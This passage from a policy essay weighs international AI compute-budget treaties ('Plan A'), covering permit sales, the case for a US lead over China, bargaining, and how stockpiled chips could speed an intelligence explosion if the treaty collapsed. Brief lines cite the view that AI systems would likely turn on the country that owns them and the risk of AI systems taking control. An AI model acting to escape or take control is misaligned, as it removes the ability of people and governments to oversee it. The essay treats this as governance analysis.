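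Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, says bringing other countries into Plan A "isn't strictly necessary", because none of them can do much with AI without the two superpowers. Friedman disagrees, noting that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would all bargain over access, exemptions and security guarantees. Friedman has the better argument, because a government that hosts an irreplaceable factory has considerable power even if it never trains a model, and the superpowers would need its help to keep chips away from non-members.

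### Paying to take risks

Some people would object to selling permits even if every state joined. In 1997 the philosopher Michael Sandel criticised plans for emissions trading. He argued that a fine carries moral disapproval while a fee is just a price, so letting rich countries pay to pollute would remove the stigma from pollution.

The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found some evidence for this effect in a study of ten day-care centres in Israel. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals there roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents had apparently begun to treat lateness as something they could buy.

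A government might treat a dangerous training run as acceptable because the developer had paid for it. Christoph's risk multiplier could encourage this. In the earlier example, a careless developer can go ahead with a 500-permit run by paying an extra $175 million.

Defenders of a market can reply that free permits authorise the same training as sold ones, and that charging at least discourages some of it. That answers the objection to selling permits but not the broader concern about treating a permit as approval. The states would need a separate body that could stop a training run however many permits the developer held. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose giving a network of national AI safety institutes the authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable.

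A fine should not be the only penalty for exceeding the limit on a single run, because a rich state would treat a fine of four times the permit price as the cost of a larger model.

### The case for keeping a lead

State D could reject a quota that froze the present ranking, and State A could reject one that erased its lead.

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies should tighten export controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models, with the aim of securing a 12 to 24 month lead over China in AI by 2028. It warns that the Chinese Communist Party could use advanced AI for repression and military advantage, and that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, but thinks their prospects are best "when the US maintains a large capabilities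 advantage".

The company stands to gain from restrictions on its competitors, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. A lead can give the leader time to be careful, but a company or government that has worked hard for a lead may be reluctant to use that time. China also has little reason to accept limits that would make its disadvantage permanent. Friedman writes that Beijing would see such a deal as "technologically enforced containment".

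A budget could preserve some of A's advantage. Suppose A has secret algorithms that are a year ahead of its rivals'. At the central rate of progress, A could do as much with its 3,750 permits as its rivals could with 10,500, and the other three have a combined quota of only 6,250. A could more than halve its training and remain ahead for as long as its algorithms stayed secret. Under Plan A, companies would publish their research, which would remove this advantage. Forethought worries that China would then be much better placed to win a renewed race, and would prefer a version that kept the present balance. It still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of AI systems taking control by more than it would increase the risk of Chinese domination.

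Kokotajlo answers those who want to keep a lead by arguing that the leading country's own AI systems endanger it. He told Rodriguez and Cox that nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on the country that owns them, whereas he thinks AI systems more likely than not would under current conditions. He also thinks a president could use superintelligence to end American democracy. If he is right, a lead is much less valuable than it looks, but the officials who would have to give it up may not agree.

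The essay *AI 2040* raises the opposite difficulty. It puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and argues that China, which is ahead in many kinds of manufacturing, may not expect to lose. In reply, a Plan A author conceded that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but argued that it would make the United States want a deal more, because "the party falling behind will have more reason". An agreement may therefore be easiest to reach when neither side is confident of winning.

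### Transparency and bargaining

Two governments that both wanted limits would still have to settle disputes about them. The essay criticises Plan A for explaining at length how the two powers would watch each other and destroy each other's compute, but hardly at all how they would decide what to permit, and it calls for game theory about those decisions too. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after their release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they reach a deal.

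Friedman similarly criticizes the plan for confusing "a shared interest with an incentive-compatible bargain". Both countries may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead and who inspects military sites. Better monitoring can show that a state broke its commitments, but it can't make those commitments attractive to the state.

The Plan A author replied that openness and mutual vulnerability would still significantly improve on the present situation. This seems true of openness, but mutual vulnerability is harder to defend, because a government would accept a definite danger to its economy before knowing how disagreements would be settled.

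A compute budget would supply some of the missing rules. With an agreed formula and ledger, leaders would not need to argue every year about how much each state may train. States would still need a way to decide which methods are too dangerous and whether a disputed run broke the limit. An independent tribunal could help, but only while the strongest members accepted its authority. The essay presents the World Trade Organization's dispute system as a model, but its appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

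Friedman would begin with narrow obligations and limited inspections that governments could reverse, outside arbitration, and a notice period for leaving. This is slower than Plan A but easier for a government to accept. During the notice period, inspectors should stay and the departing state should remain bound by its quota. Otherwise, it could use the time to get ahead.

### Chips that pile up during a slowdown

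Negotiators also have to plan for the treaty's collapse. Friedman reports that Plan A puts the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at about 48%, equivalent to a steady risk of roughly 6% a year. Alexander gives two precedents in Astral Codex Ten. The New START limits on nuclear weapons expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

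Limiting only training could make a collapse of the treaty more dangerous. Suppose the four states keep their budget of 10,000 permits but double their chips every year, using the extra ones to serve customers. After three years they own 8 million H100s, enough for 100,000 permits' worth of training a year. If the treaty then failed, they could use all those chips for training. With three years of better algorithms, they could do about 180 times as much training as in the year before the agreement.

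Forethought compares the accumulated chips to dry tinder. In Plan A, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Forethought calculates that an explosion that originally would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

One commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* rejects these figures because some experiments take a week however many chips are available. That makes a single day hard to believe, but even if the explosion were only five times faster, a year would shrink to about ten weeks, leaving governments little time to respond. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, apparently by one of the plan's authors, accepts that a failed pause could leave the world worse off for this reason, but judges that a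 simple slowdown would probably still be better than none.

Forethought leans towards stopping hardware growth first and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. If this proved too risky, governments could still build more data centres later, but they would find it very hard to demolish ones that already earned money. However, some software advances make a model's reasoning harder for people to follow, and new methods can leak to secret projects.

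For the four states, this would mean capping chips as well as training. The chip cap would make the treaty's collapse less dangerous, but A would have to give up more to join, because its companies could no longer expand the data centres that serve their customers.
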